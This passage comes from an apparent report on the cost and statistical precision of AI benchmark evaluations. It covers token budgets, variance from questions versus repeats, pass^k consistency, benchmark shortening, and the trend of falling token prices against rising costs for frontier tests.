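| GPQA Diamond | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% |

The difference in the last row is only two questions and could easily be due to chance, but the differences in the other rows are statistically significant. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest model led at 512 tokens, probably because it gave short answers while the others were still reasoning.

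Some of the changes in rank depend on which models finish their answers. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B ran out of tokens on 59.7% of the GPQA Diamond questions. On MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, GPT-OSS 20B had the highest overall score at that limit, but Qwen-3 32B did best on the questions that all four models finished. The overall score may matter to a customer who has to keep answers short, but it is misleading as a measure of which model reasons better.

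These limits are far smaller than those in agent tests, and the models are small by 2026 standards. The results show that rankings can reverse, but not how often they do among leading models given millions of tokens.

### FrontierMath Erdős and MirrorCode

Some tests are so hard that even a large budget leaves most tasks unsolved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had answered by August 2026. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Five AI systems each had a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%).

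At the full budget, testing one system costs $20,400 and testing all five costs $102,000. If Astra used all of its budget, its two solutions cost $10,200 each. A dollar limit also gives models with different prices different numbers of tokens. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, $300 buys at most 6 million, while a model at half the price could write twice as many.

The score is for one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. It doesn't show which of the other problems Astra could solve with more attempts, money or time. Epoch AI reports that people or AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68 problems. Nobody knows how much work the remaining open problems would take, so a tester can't base the budget on human time.

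In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not, on work that would take a human engineer weeks. A run of 1 billion tokens would cost $200 at 20 cents per million tokens, or $1,200 at $1.20 per million. Even the 100-million-token limit in AISI's longest cyber test would have stopped such a run after a tenth of its tokens.

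### When more tokens add little

Large budgets don't help on every long task. AISI acknowledges that METR's results suggest some software engineering tasks may not keep benefiting from higher budgets. METR's original paper on time horizons says its models had enough tokens for their performance to plateau. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro above 16 million tokens fits this, as does the finding in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that accuracy stopped improving in its more expensive runs.

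MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens for models from every period it examined, and that this number grew over time. A token limit that was high enough for last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's, even on the same tasks.

AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. This would explain the flat curve on HealthBench, where the model has no way to test its answer. But being able to check isn't enough, since the models on SWE-Bench Pro could run code and still gained little from the largest budgets.

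### Forecasting expensive results from cheap runs

If each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points, a tester could measure scores at a few small budgets and extrapolate to larger ones. In the earlier example, scores of 5% at 2 million tokens and 10.4% at 4 million would correctly predict 30% at 50 million. If the curve levelled off at 10 million, the forecast would be too high, and the tester could not tell this from the two smaller runs.

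In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues find that a model's successful runs at any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. The chance of success on that task therefore stays low, rises steeply around a certain budget and then flattens. Adding up these curves, which rise at different budgets for different tasks, gives the smooth line that testers see for the whole suite. The line keeps rising only if the suite has more tasks that the model can solve with a larger budget.

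Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models with just 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation ran each of 107 tasks five times, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. That allows up to 26.75 billion tokens in total, compared with 20 million for the short runs. At 20 cents per million tokens, the full evaluation would cost up to $5,350 and the short runs up to $4.

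Telling two generations of models apart is easier than predicting how either will score at 50 million tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve, and those tasks matter most in a test for dangerous abilities. They conclude that testers will still need longer runs, which forecasts can supplement. AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", the budget beyond which more tokens no longer increase the range of tasks a model can solve.

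## How many questions and repeats a score needs

Even with a large enough token budget, one run of a benchmark gives only an estimate of what a model can do. A different set of questions would have produced a different score, and so would a second run on the same questions. A tester can reduce the error by paying for more questions or more repeats, but a dollar spent on additional questions usually reduces it more.

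### Two sources of error

Some questions are harder than others, so a score depends on which questions are in the benchmark. The between-question variance measures how much a model's chance of success differs from one question to another. Chance also affects each answer, because a model may solve a question on one run and fail it on the next. The within-question variance measures this. For a question that the model solves with probability *p*, it is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and zero if the model always or never succeeds. For *N* questions and *K* repeats:

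**variance of the score = between-question variance / N + within-question variance / (N × K)**

The square root of this variance is the standard error. About 95% of the time, the true score lies within two standard errors of the measured one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the formula by treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions.

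More questions shrink both terms, while more repeats shrink only the second. Suppose the between-question variance is 0.15, the within-question variance is 0.10, and each answer costs 20 cents, as in the first worked example:

| Design | Cost | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 questions, 1 repeat | $20 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points |
| 100 questions, 5 repeats | $100 | 4.1 points | ±8.1 points |
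| 500 questions, 1 repeat | $100 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |

Even unlimited repeats of the 100 questions would leave a standard error of 3.9 points.

A tester who treats five repeats of 100 questions as 500 independent answers will calculate a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 4.1. Miller's method avoids this mistake by averaging the repeats of each question first and then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages.

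*E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step work in software products and runs each task three times. The best-scoring model, Kimi-K3, solved 73.8% of tasks on average. It solved 87.6% at least once and 58.8% all three times, which leaves 28.8% with mixed results. These figures imply that the within-question and between-question variances are both about 0.10. Running each task three times therefore reduced the standard error by about 18% compared with running it once, while running three times as many tasks once each would have reduced it by 42%.

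A benchmark can also contain less information than its number of questions suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several questions about it. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. The test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

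Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token, to avoid repeats. In his example of a true-or-false test, the model's success rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At zero temperature, the model always answers a question correctly if its success rate on that question was above 50%, and otherwise always gets it wrong. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The error of a single run stays the same, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

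### When repeats are the better purchase

Repeats make sense when a benchmark has few tasks and new ones are expensive to write. Minimising the variance for a fixed total budget gives:

**best number of repeats = √[(within-question variance × cost of adding a task) / (between-question variance × cost of one run)]**

With the variances above, the best number of repeats is about six for a task that costs $500 to write and $10 to run. If the tester evaluates ten models, each repeat costs $100 in total, and the best number falls to about two. If suitable tasks already exist and cost nothing to add, the best choice is to run as many as possible, once each. For a single long exercise such as AISI's The Last Ones, repeats are the only way to get more data.

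Repeats also help more when two models are compared on the same test. The same questions tend to be hard for both, so much of the between-question variance cancels out in the difference between their scores. The next table gives the standard error of that difference, with the same variances as before. The correlation measures how closely the models' success rates agree across questions.

| Comparison | 100 questions, 1 repeat | 100 questions, 5 repeats | 500 questions, 1 repeat |
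|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Different questions for each model | 7.1 points | 5.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Same questions, correlation 0.5 | 5.9 points | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Same questions, correlation 0.9 | 4.8 points | 2.6 points | 2.1 points |

When two models agree closely, running each question five times is almost as good as using five times as many questions. Two versions of one model, or one model at two effort settings, are likely to agree this closely. Using the same questions for both models adds no cost, but the tester needs both models' results on every question, and many published comparisons give only the totals.

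A real difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 questions, five repeats and a correlation of 0.9, the difference still has to be more than 7 points.

Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 questions if the models' results correlate at 0.5 and don't vary between runs. He seems to have made a slip, using a variance of 1/9 for the difference when his assumptions give 1/12. With 1/12, about 730 questions would be enough.

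Reasoning models vary between runs, which raises the number of questions needed. With the variances in the table and a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,050 questions with one answer each, or 1,660 questions with five answers each. At 20 cents an answer, the first design costs $610 per model and the second $1,660. Repeats reduce the number of questions someone has to write, but here they nearly triple the cost of running the test.

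### What 80 repeats can settle

*Don't Pass@k* shows how many repeats it can take to rank models on small tests. It ran 20 configurations (open models or effort settings) 80 times each on four 30-problem mathematics competitions, producing 192,000 answers. The runs took 7,445 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 processors and generated 2.93 billion output tokens, which would cost about $58,500 at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million. Each configuration answered the same 9,600 prompts, but the time required ranged from 48 to 894 GPU-hours.

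After 10 repeats, about 95% of pairs of models were in the same order as after all 80, but the full ranking took much longer to settle. With 11 models, it took an average of 27 repeats on one competition and 44 on another, and on AIME 2025 it hadn't settled after 80. With all 20 models, 80 repeats did not reliably settle the ranking on any of the four competitions.

Models with nearly equal scores take the most repeats to rank. In a simulation with 30 questions, the paper compares two models with true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 repeats, the better model ranked first only 84% of the time. Getting the order right about 95% of the time took 199 repeats, or 5,970 answers from each model. A tester who doesn't care about a difference of 1.3 points can save most of the cost of those answers by reporting a tie.

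These results concern the order of models on the same 30 problems. The paper's error intervals include the variation between repeats but not the variation from the choice of problems. With the variances used above, 80 repeats of 30 questions reduce the error from repeats to 0.6 points, but the total standard error is still 7.1 points. A claim about mathematical ability in general needs the 7.1-point figure, because the 0.6-point figure is appropriate only for a claim about one competition's problems.

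### Eight repeats of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Repeats are much more expensive for agents. Eight repeats would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to $320,000, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts eight repeats of PaperBench at more than $75,000 for a single agent. By April 2026 the leaderboard had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

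The extra $280,000 would make the scores only modestly more precise. If the variances in the example applied, eight repeats would narrow the error bar on each score by 19% and the error bar on a difference between two agents, with a correlation of 0.5, by 29%. On CORE-Bench Hard, which has only 45 tasks, the standard error of a score would drop from 7.5 points to 6.0.

Repeated runs would also show how often an agent solves the same task, which a single run cannot. This information may be worth the price to a customer who plans to have an agent handle the same kind of request thousands of times. The tester could limit the repeats to a few agents or benchmarks.

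### Measuring consistency with pass^k

The standard measure of consistency is pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it along with a test of customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return one item and exchange another. The agent talks to the customer and changes records in a database, following the shop's rules. The scorer checks whether the final database is correct and whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

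The simulated customer words its messages differently on each run, so repeats test whether the agent can handle the same request in slightly different conversations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers the benchmark well suited to this because errors can build up over a long conversation.

If a tester runs each task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed, the estimate is:

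**pass^k = average over tasks of (number of ways to choose k of the c successes) / (number of ways to choose k of the n runs)**

For a task with three successes in four runs, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. Squaring the 75% success rate would give 56%, and squaring overestimates pass^2 on average because the success rate comes from only four runs. The formula needs at least *k* runs of every task, so measuring pass^8 costs at least eight times as much as running each task once.

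On the 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61.2% of the time, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. This is a large fall, although raising 0.6 to the eighth power would predict a much larger one, to 1.7%. That prediction assumes that the agent has the same 60% chance on every task. Three imaginary agents with the same average show why this matters:

| Chance of success on each task | Between-question variance | Within-question variance | pass^8 |
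|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% on every task | 0 | 0.24 | 1.7% |
| 100% on a fifth of tasks, 50% on the rest | 0.04 | 0.20 | 20.3% |
| 100% on three fifths of tasks, 0% on the rest | 0.24 | 0 | 60% |

An agent with an average success rate of 60% has a pass^8 of at least 1.7%, and it is higher if some tasks are harder than others. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo at least 40 times on each retail task and found success rates across the whole range, so a real agent with that average should have a pass^8 between 1.7% and 60%.

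An agent with that average could therefore be unpredictable on every request, or it could reliably handle some requests and always fail others. The second kind of agent is easier to use safely, because its operator can have a person handle the requests it fails.

Newer agents still give inconsistent results across runs. On *E-Bench*, GPT-5.5 solved 83.0% of tasks in at least one of three runs but only 57.6% in all three.

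Pass^k can also reward agents on tasks that require no action. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that an agent that does nothing passes the original τ-bench airline tasks 38% of the time. An agent that always correctly takes no action on those tasks will look perfectly consistent on them, even if it is erratic on the others.

Each run of a retail task cost 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer, so one pass through the tasks costs about $70 and eight passes about $560. Yao and colleagues put the cost of one pass at around $200, which is closer to the price of three passes, the minimum they used for their main results.

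### Shortening benchmarks of questions and answers

The high cost of repeats has led researchers to look for questions they can leave out. Many use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker together. In its simplest form:

**chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

The tester first estimates each question's difficulty from the results of earlier models. A new model then answers a small selection of the questions, and the tester uses its answers to estimate its ability and predict its score on the full benchmark. Questions that the model has a 50% chance of solving provide the most information about its ability. A question with a 5% or 95% chance provides about a fifth as much, because the tester can usually guess the result beforehand.

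*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes several large savings on benchmarks with fixed questions and answers:

- tinyBenchmarks used item response theory to reduce MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.
- Another project reduced the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of several tests, from 29,000 examples to 180.
- Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM, a broad benchmark from Stanford, kept nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computation.

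The original HELM evaluation of 30 models cost about $100,000, so a saving of that size would reduce the cost to between $500 and $1,000.

Perlitz and colleagues used their result to design Flash-HELM, a procedure that gives every model a short test and reserves longer tests for the models near the top of the ranking. Lower-ranked models get less precise scores, but few readers need to know whether a model is 24th or 25th.

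Part of the saving is possible because these benchmarks were so large. By the variance formula, 1,000 random questions from a test like MMLU would give a standard error of at most 1.6 points. Choosing questions carefully adds to the saving, since 100 random questions could give a standard error of 5 points.

These results come from 2023 and early 2024, before reasoning models were available. If current models solve nearly all of the selected questions, the short test can't distinguish between them, and the tester has to choose harder questions.

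Item response theory also allows adaptive selection, in which a model's answers so far determine its next question. A model that does well gets harder questions. This works well for short questions but less well for agents, because a tester who waits for each result can't run all the tasks at once. Choosing tasks in small batches would save some of the lost time.

### Shortening agent benchmarks

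Agent benchmarks can't shrink as much because they have far fewer tasks. A 100-fold cut would leave three of Online Mind2Web's 300 tasks and none of CORE-Bench Hard's 45. Results also depend on the scaffold, so tasks that distinguish between agents in one scaffold may not in another.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tested a simple rule on results from eight benchmarks. The rule keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agent runs solved. The savings below are for one agent with a typical cost:

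| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | Saving per agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | $70 |
| SWE-bench Verified, short version | 50 | 21 | $95 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 93 | $39 |
| τ-bench, airline | 50 | 28 | $10 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | $44 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | $189 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | not available |

The rule removed between 44% and 70% of tasks, making a benchmark about 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* rounds this up to between 2 and 3.5 times. Across the six benchmarks with cost data, the typical cost per agent would fall from about $720 to $280.

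Ndzomga estimates the dollar savings by assuming that every task costs the same. Hard tasks probably cost more, since agents tend to keep working on them until they reach a limit, so dropping them may save more than estimated. The eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four tasks in the 30–70% range, too few for the rule to work.

The shorter tests kept rankings mostly intact. The average rank correlation with the full benchmark was about 0.95 for agents added later and 0.93 for agents in a scaffold that had not been used to choose the tasks. Random selections of the same size did worse on several benchmarks, and on Online Mind2Web the correlation for one selection fell as low as 0.54. On Terminal-Bench, however, random selection did as well as the rule, with an average correlation of 0.98. That benchmark had results from 101 agents and five runs of each task, so its data were less noisy.

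The correlations are also somewhat too favourable, because Ndzomga compared each agent's score on the selected tasks with its full score from the same runs, and the full score includes those tasks. A fresh run of the short test would probably agree less closely with the full score. A high correlation across agents of very different ability also doesn't mean that the test can separate two similar ones. With only 15 tasks left, a score on CORE-Bench Hard could have a standard error of nearly 13 points.

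*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports no general way to shorten tests that require an agent or tester to train models. Their cost comes mainly from the training runs, which can't be shortened without changing the test.

### Stopping repeats early

A tester can also save money by deciding the number of repeats during the test. *Don't Pass@k* recommends choosing an acceptable error interval in advance, recalculating the interval as results come in, and stopping once it is narrow enough.

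Suppose a tester has 100 questions and wants to know a model's average on them to within 2 points. If the within-question variance is 0.10, this takes about ten repeats of each question, or $200 at 20 cents an answer. A more consistent model with a variance of 0.02 needs only two repeats, which cost $40. Running ten repeats for both models would cost $400 instead of $240.

The stopping rule should depend on the width of the interval. A tester who instead checks after every repeat and stops as soon as one model seems ahead will declare too many false winners, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak.

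### What a shortened test can miss

Shortened tests are better at ranking models than at measuring how much they can do. Ndzomga used the selected tasks to predict each agent's score on the full benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in agents' scores when the other agents included some with the same scaffold, but only 65% when the scaffold was new. On Online Mind2Web, the predictions for a new scaffold were worse than assuming every agent had the average score. Ndzomga advises against using the short tests for claims about absolute ability.

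These selections also depend on earlier results. Five to ten agents must complete the full benchmark before a selection is usable, and about 15 before it is stable. The evidence that a selection keeps working over time covers only three and a half months of new Terminal-Bench agents. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark again after a large jump in ability, so a selection saves little when a new model differs greatly from earlier ones.

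The bigger problem for a safety reviewer is that the rule removes the hardest tasks. Ndzomga found that removing them was the main reason the rule worked, since tasks that almost every agent fails add noise to a ranking. But the reviewer may most want to see results on tasks that no earlier agent has solved. If a benchmark has ten such tasks and a new model solves three, the short test will miss all three.

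A reviewer could use the short test for ranking and run the unsolved tasks separately. Those tasks need large token budgets and many repeats, because a few failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a task. The next table shows the highest success rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a series of failures. The table's costs assume $10 per run, the average in AISI's cyber tests with up to 50 million tokens.

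| Runs, all failed | Success rate could be as high as | Cost per task |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | $10 |
| 5 | 45% | $50 |
| 10 | 26% | $100 |
| 59 | 5% | $590 |
| 299 | 1% | $2,990 |

A reviewer who only needs to know whether the model can ever do the task can stop at the first success. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would need about three runs on average, which would cost $33. Most of the money goes to tasks the model rarely or never solves. Ruling out a success rate above 5% on all 71 tasks in AISI's cyber suite would cost about $42,000.

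## Falling token prices and rising use

The cost of reaching a fixed score tends to fall, and a score that only an expensive model can reach one year is often available from a much cheaper model the next. Testing the highest-scoring model has still become more expensive, because a new record usually takes a larger model or more reasoning.

### A fixed score on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for about $27 per task, based on o3-pro's later pricing. Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.493 per task, a 54-fold drop in cost, according to the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per task, about a fiftieth of the o3 preview's cost.

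The size of the fall depends on the price assumed for o3. It is about 400-fold at the forum post's figure of $200 per task, which is close to the o1-pro price, and about 40-fold at ARC Prize's original estimate of $20.

Testing the best model on ARC Prize's newest benchmark was still expensive. At $0.52 per task, 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles cost $52. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold cost $26,098, almost ten times as much as o3's six-attempt run on the semi-private puzzles. An old test may be cheaper to run, but once models solve nearly all of it, it shows little about what the best model can do.

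### Measuring both trends

In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025, revised March 2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured both trends on the same data. They multiplied token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs by list prices from Artificial Analysis that the Internet Archive had saved. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025, and each is the lowest any provider charged for the model at the time.

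The paper covers three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of mock AIME mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI often runs a benchmark 8 to 16 times, but Gundlach and colleagues count the tokens of a single run, so their figures are well below what Epoch AI's repeated runs would have cost.

They then used a regression to estimate how the cost of a benchmark changes over time among models with the same score:

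**log(cost of the benchmark) = constant + a × log-odds of the score + b × time**

The log-odds of a score is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The term for the score accounts for better models costing more, so *b* shows how fast the cost changes at a fixed score. The main estimates leave out any model that costs more and scores lower than an earlier one, since a customer looking for the best deal would not choose it. A factor of 5 in the table means that the same score costs a fifth as much a year later:

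| Benchmark | Price points | Yearly fall | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.68 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The evidence is good for the two question-and-answer tests but poor for SWE-bench Verified, the only agent test of the three. The SWE-bench data fit anything from a 1.5-fold price rise to a 32-fold fall, so the paper doesn't establish any decline for agent tests, which cost the most to run.

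The cost also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. It fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

To estimate how much of the decline came from better technology, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can host these models and sell access, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The price of reaching a fixed score with them fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and AIME. Cheaper hardware explains about 1.4-fold of that, which leaves roughly 3-fold for better models and software. These results depend on which models are included. With all open-weight models, the price on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold, and the interval included a price increase.

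While prices fell, the cost of running a record-setting model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can happen. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

The range of 3 to 18 comes from very few models, with seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks. One unusually expensive model could change the rate a great deal, so the direction of the trend is more believable than its size.

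Most testers also run models that don't set records. Across all the models in the data, the average cost of a GPQA Diamond run rose, while the average for SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat, though some models cost thousands of dollars. Falling prices have therefore done little to lower the bill for a group that tests a typical mix of models, but its bill hasn't necessarily risen 18-fold.

Higher spending accounts for only some of the progress on benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when cost was held fixed. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, record scores rose only 12% to 14% faster than cost-adjusted scores, so nearly all of the progress there would have occurred without higher spending.

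### Why Epoch AI's earlier estimates are larger

Epoch AI had earlier reported that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Those figures track the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, but they don't account for how many tokens it uses. If a reasoning model costs a tenth as much per token as an earlier model but writes five times as many tokens, the cost of the test only halves.

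Epoch AI's estimate also starts a year earlier than that of Gundlach and colleagues. It covers April 2023 to March 2025, which includes the early years of the market, when prices may have been falling unusually fast. Gundlach and colleagues have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The 900-fold annual price decline seems to come from the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI lists four models for that score, from GPT-4o at $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to Microsoft's Phi 4 at $0.12 that December, a 62-fold fall in seven months. A line fitted to the four prices falls slightly less, and extending it to a full year gives roughly 900, so the figure is an extrapolation rather than an observed twelve-month decline. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines are recent and may not last.

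Counting tokens can also overstate how fast the cost of reaching a given score is falling. Epoch AI compared two ways to score about 27% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens at high effort in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort that December. The newer model used about a ninth of the tokens but was only about three times cheaper, so its price per token must have been nearly three times as high. An index of token prices would show an increase, even though the same score had become cheaper.

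In September 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, of a 13-fold fall in price each year. It accounts for the number of tokens each model uses, so its method is much closer to that of *The Price of Progress*. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the data start in 2023 and cover five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the report's pre-2023 figures are extrapolations.

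One of the report's examples is the falling cost of scoring about 81% on GPQA Diamond. According to Pplware, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 reached that score for $0.30 per question, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached it less than 18 months later for $0.0004. (The article calls the first model o3, but the release date fits o3-mini.) The cost for all 198 questions fell from about $59 to $0.08, a decline of more than 80-fold a year. A striking pair of models can therefore suggest a much faster decline than the average across benchmarks.

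Emberson and Roodman always choose the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Customers don't switch models that often, and developers may train models specifically for well-known tests. The cost of useful work has therefore probably fallen more slowly than 13-fold a year.

### What happens to list prices

A tester who has already chosen a model gains little from these declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 list prices for text and code models and found that a model's own price fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Over the same period, the average price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by about 7% a year.

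To adjust for quality, Zhu estimated each model's ability from its benchmark scores and then compared prices at equal ability. By this estimate, prices fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The entire fall came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price.

A price drop of 40% a year is much slower than a 13-fold drop, which is 92%. Zhu measures the price per token, rather than per completed task, across the whole market, while Epoch AI tracks only the cheapest way to reach a particular score.

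Zhu's result also depends heavily on the months it includes:

| Period | Yearly change in price per token at equal ability |
|---|---:|
| January 2025 to August 2026 | 52% fall |
| January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% fall |
| February 2025 to July 2026 | 35% fall |

The first version of the paper, from August 2026, used the longest period. Zhu's November revision dropped the final month because its prices came from live web pages, while all the earlier prices came from archived copies. Nearly all the listings, each for one model from one provider, changed between the two sources, which made prices appear to fall. Among the 203 models with a price in both months, the median change was zero.

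The decline was uneven even within the shorter period. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when the data first included models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Zhu flagged six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the ability scale because they behaved differently for newer models, possibly because those models had been trained on the questions. Removing the six barely changed the order of the models but lowered the main estimate from 40% to 29% a year.

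A tester would find the cost of a completed task more useful than the price per token. The August version also reported a result for cost per task, but Zhu has withdrawn it. Depending on the method and starting month, the revised figures range from a 38% yearly fall to a 120% yearly rise, and every interval includes zero change. Artificial Analysis measured the models' token use only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months, so the data can't show whether a model's token use rose or fell.

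Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a similar split between cheap and expensive models. Token prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but did not decline steadily for flagship models, the ones safety reviewers most often need to test.

### A projection for the hardest tasks

Testing what the best models can do gets cheaper only if token prices fall faster than token use grows. If time horizons double every four months, the hardest task a model can solve becomes eight times as long each year.

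AISI's data on task length and tokens allow more than one reading of how quickly token use would rise. The next table works out the yearly growth in tokens for the hardest task, and in its cost if the price per token stays flat, falls 40% a year (Zhu's main estimate) or falls 59% (the fastest of Zhu's alternative estimates):

| How tokens relate to human time | Growth in tokens | Cost, flat price | Cost, price falls 40% | Cost, price falls 59% |
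|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7 | 4.3× | 4.3× | 2.6× | 1.8× |
| Tokens grow in direct proportion | 8× | 8× | 4.8× | 3.3× |
| Human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7 | 19.5× | 19.5× | 11.7× | 8.0× |

The cost rises in every case. Token prices would have to fall 77% to 95% a year to keep it level. The flat-price column may be the most realistic, because the hardest tasks need flagship models, and OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor.

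AISI's 20-hour cyber exercise costs at least $6 per run at 20 cents per million tokens. A year later, a 160-hour task would cost between $26 and $117 at the same token price.

Comparing the 8-fold growth in tokens with the 10-fold fall in the cost of a fixed score doesn't show that the hardest tasks are getting cheaper. The 10-fold figure already includes the savings from newer models using fewer tokens, so it doesn't measure the fall in token prices alone. Much of the fall also comes from small, cheap models reaching an old score, and those models can't do the hardest new tasks.

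The projection assumes that a task of a given length will keep needing the same number of tokens. If new models needed half as many each year, the 8-fold growth would shrink to 4-fold. The FrontierMath comparison shows that savings of this size are possible, at least on tasks that an older model could already do. There is much less evidence about savings on tasks that no earlier model could solve.

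A separate, rough check is Redwood Research's estimate that models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. At a constant 3%, the model's cost rises in proportion to the task's length. If a skilled person earns $100 an hour, the model would cost $60 for a 20-hour task and $480 for a 160-hour one. Redwood Research's point is that this is still cheap compared with hiring the person, but the tester has to pay eight times as much for each run.

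### Testing early or waiting for lower prices

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argues that these trends are a reason to pay for expensive tests early. A model can do more when its user spends more on running it, so a tester with a large budget can find abilities that are still too expensive for ordinary use. Because the price of those abilities then falls quickly, the tests show what many people will soon be able to do, while there is still time to prepare. Cottier thinks thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

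The o3 preview fits this argument well. It scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $4,560 per puzzle, a price almost nobody could have paid in everyday use. A better score now costs 52 cents per puzzle.

Waiting has an obvious attraction, since the same fall in prices would make the test cheaper. Suppose a harmful task costs $1,000 in model calls today and would come within reach of many more people at $10. The table shows how long that would take, and what a test with 100 runs would cost after a year's delay:

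| Yearly fall in cost | Time until the task costs $10 | Cost of 100 runs now | Cost of 100 runs in a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5-fold | 2.9 years | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 13-fold | 1.8 years | $100,000 | $7,700 |

The tester who waits saves at least $80,000 but loses between a third and more than half of the warning time. When the price falls faster, waiting saves more money but leaves less warning time.

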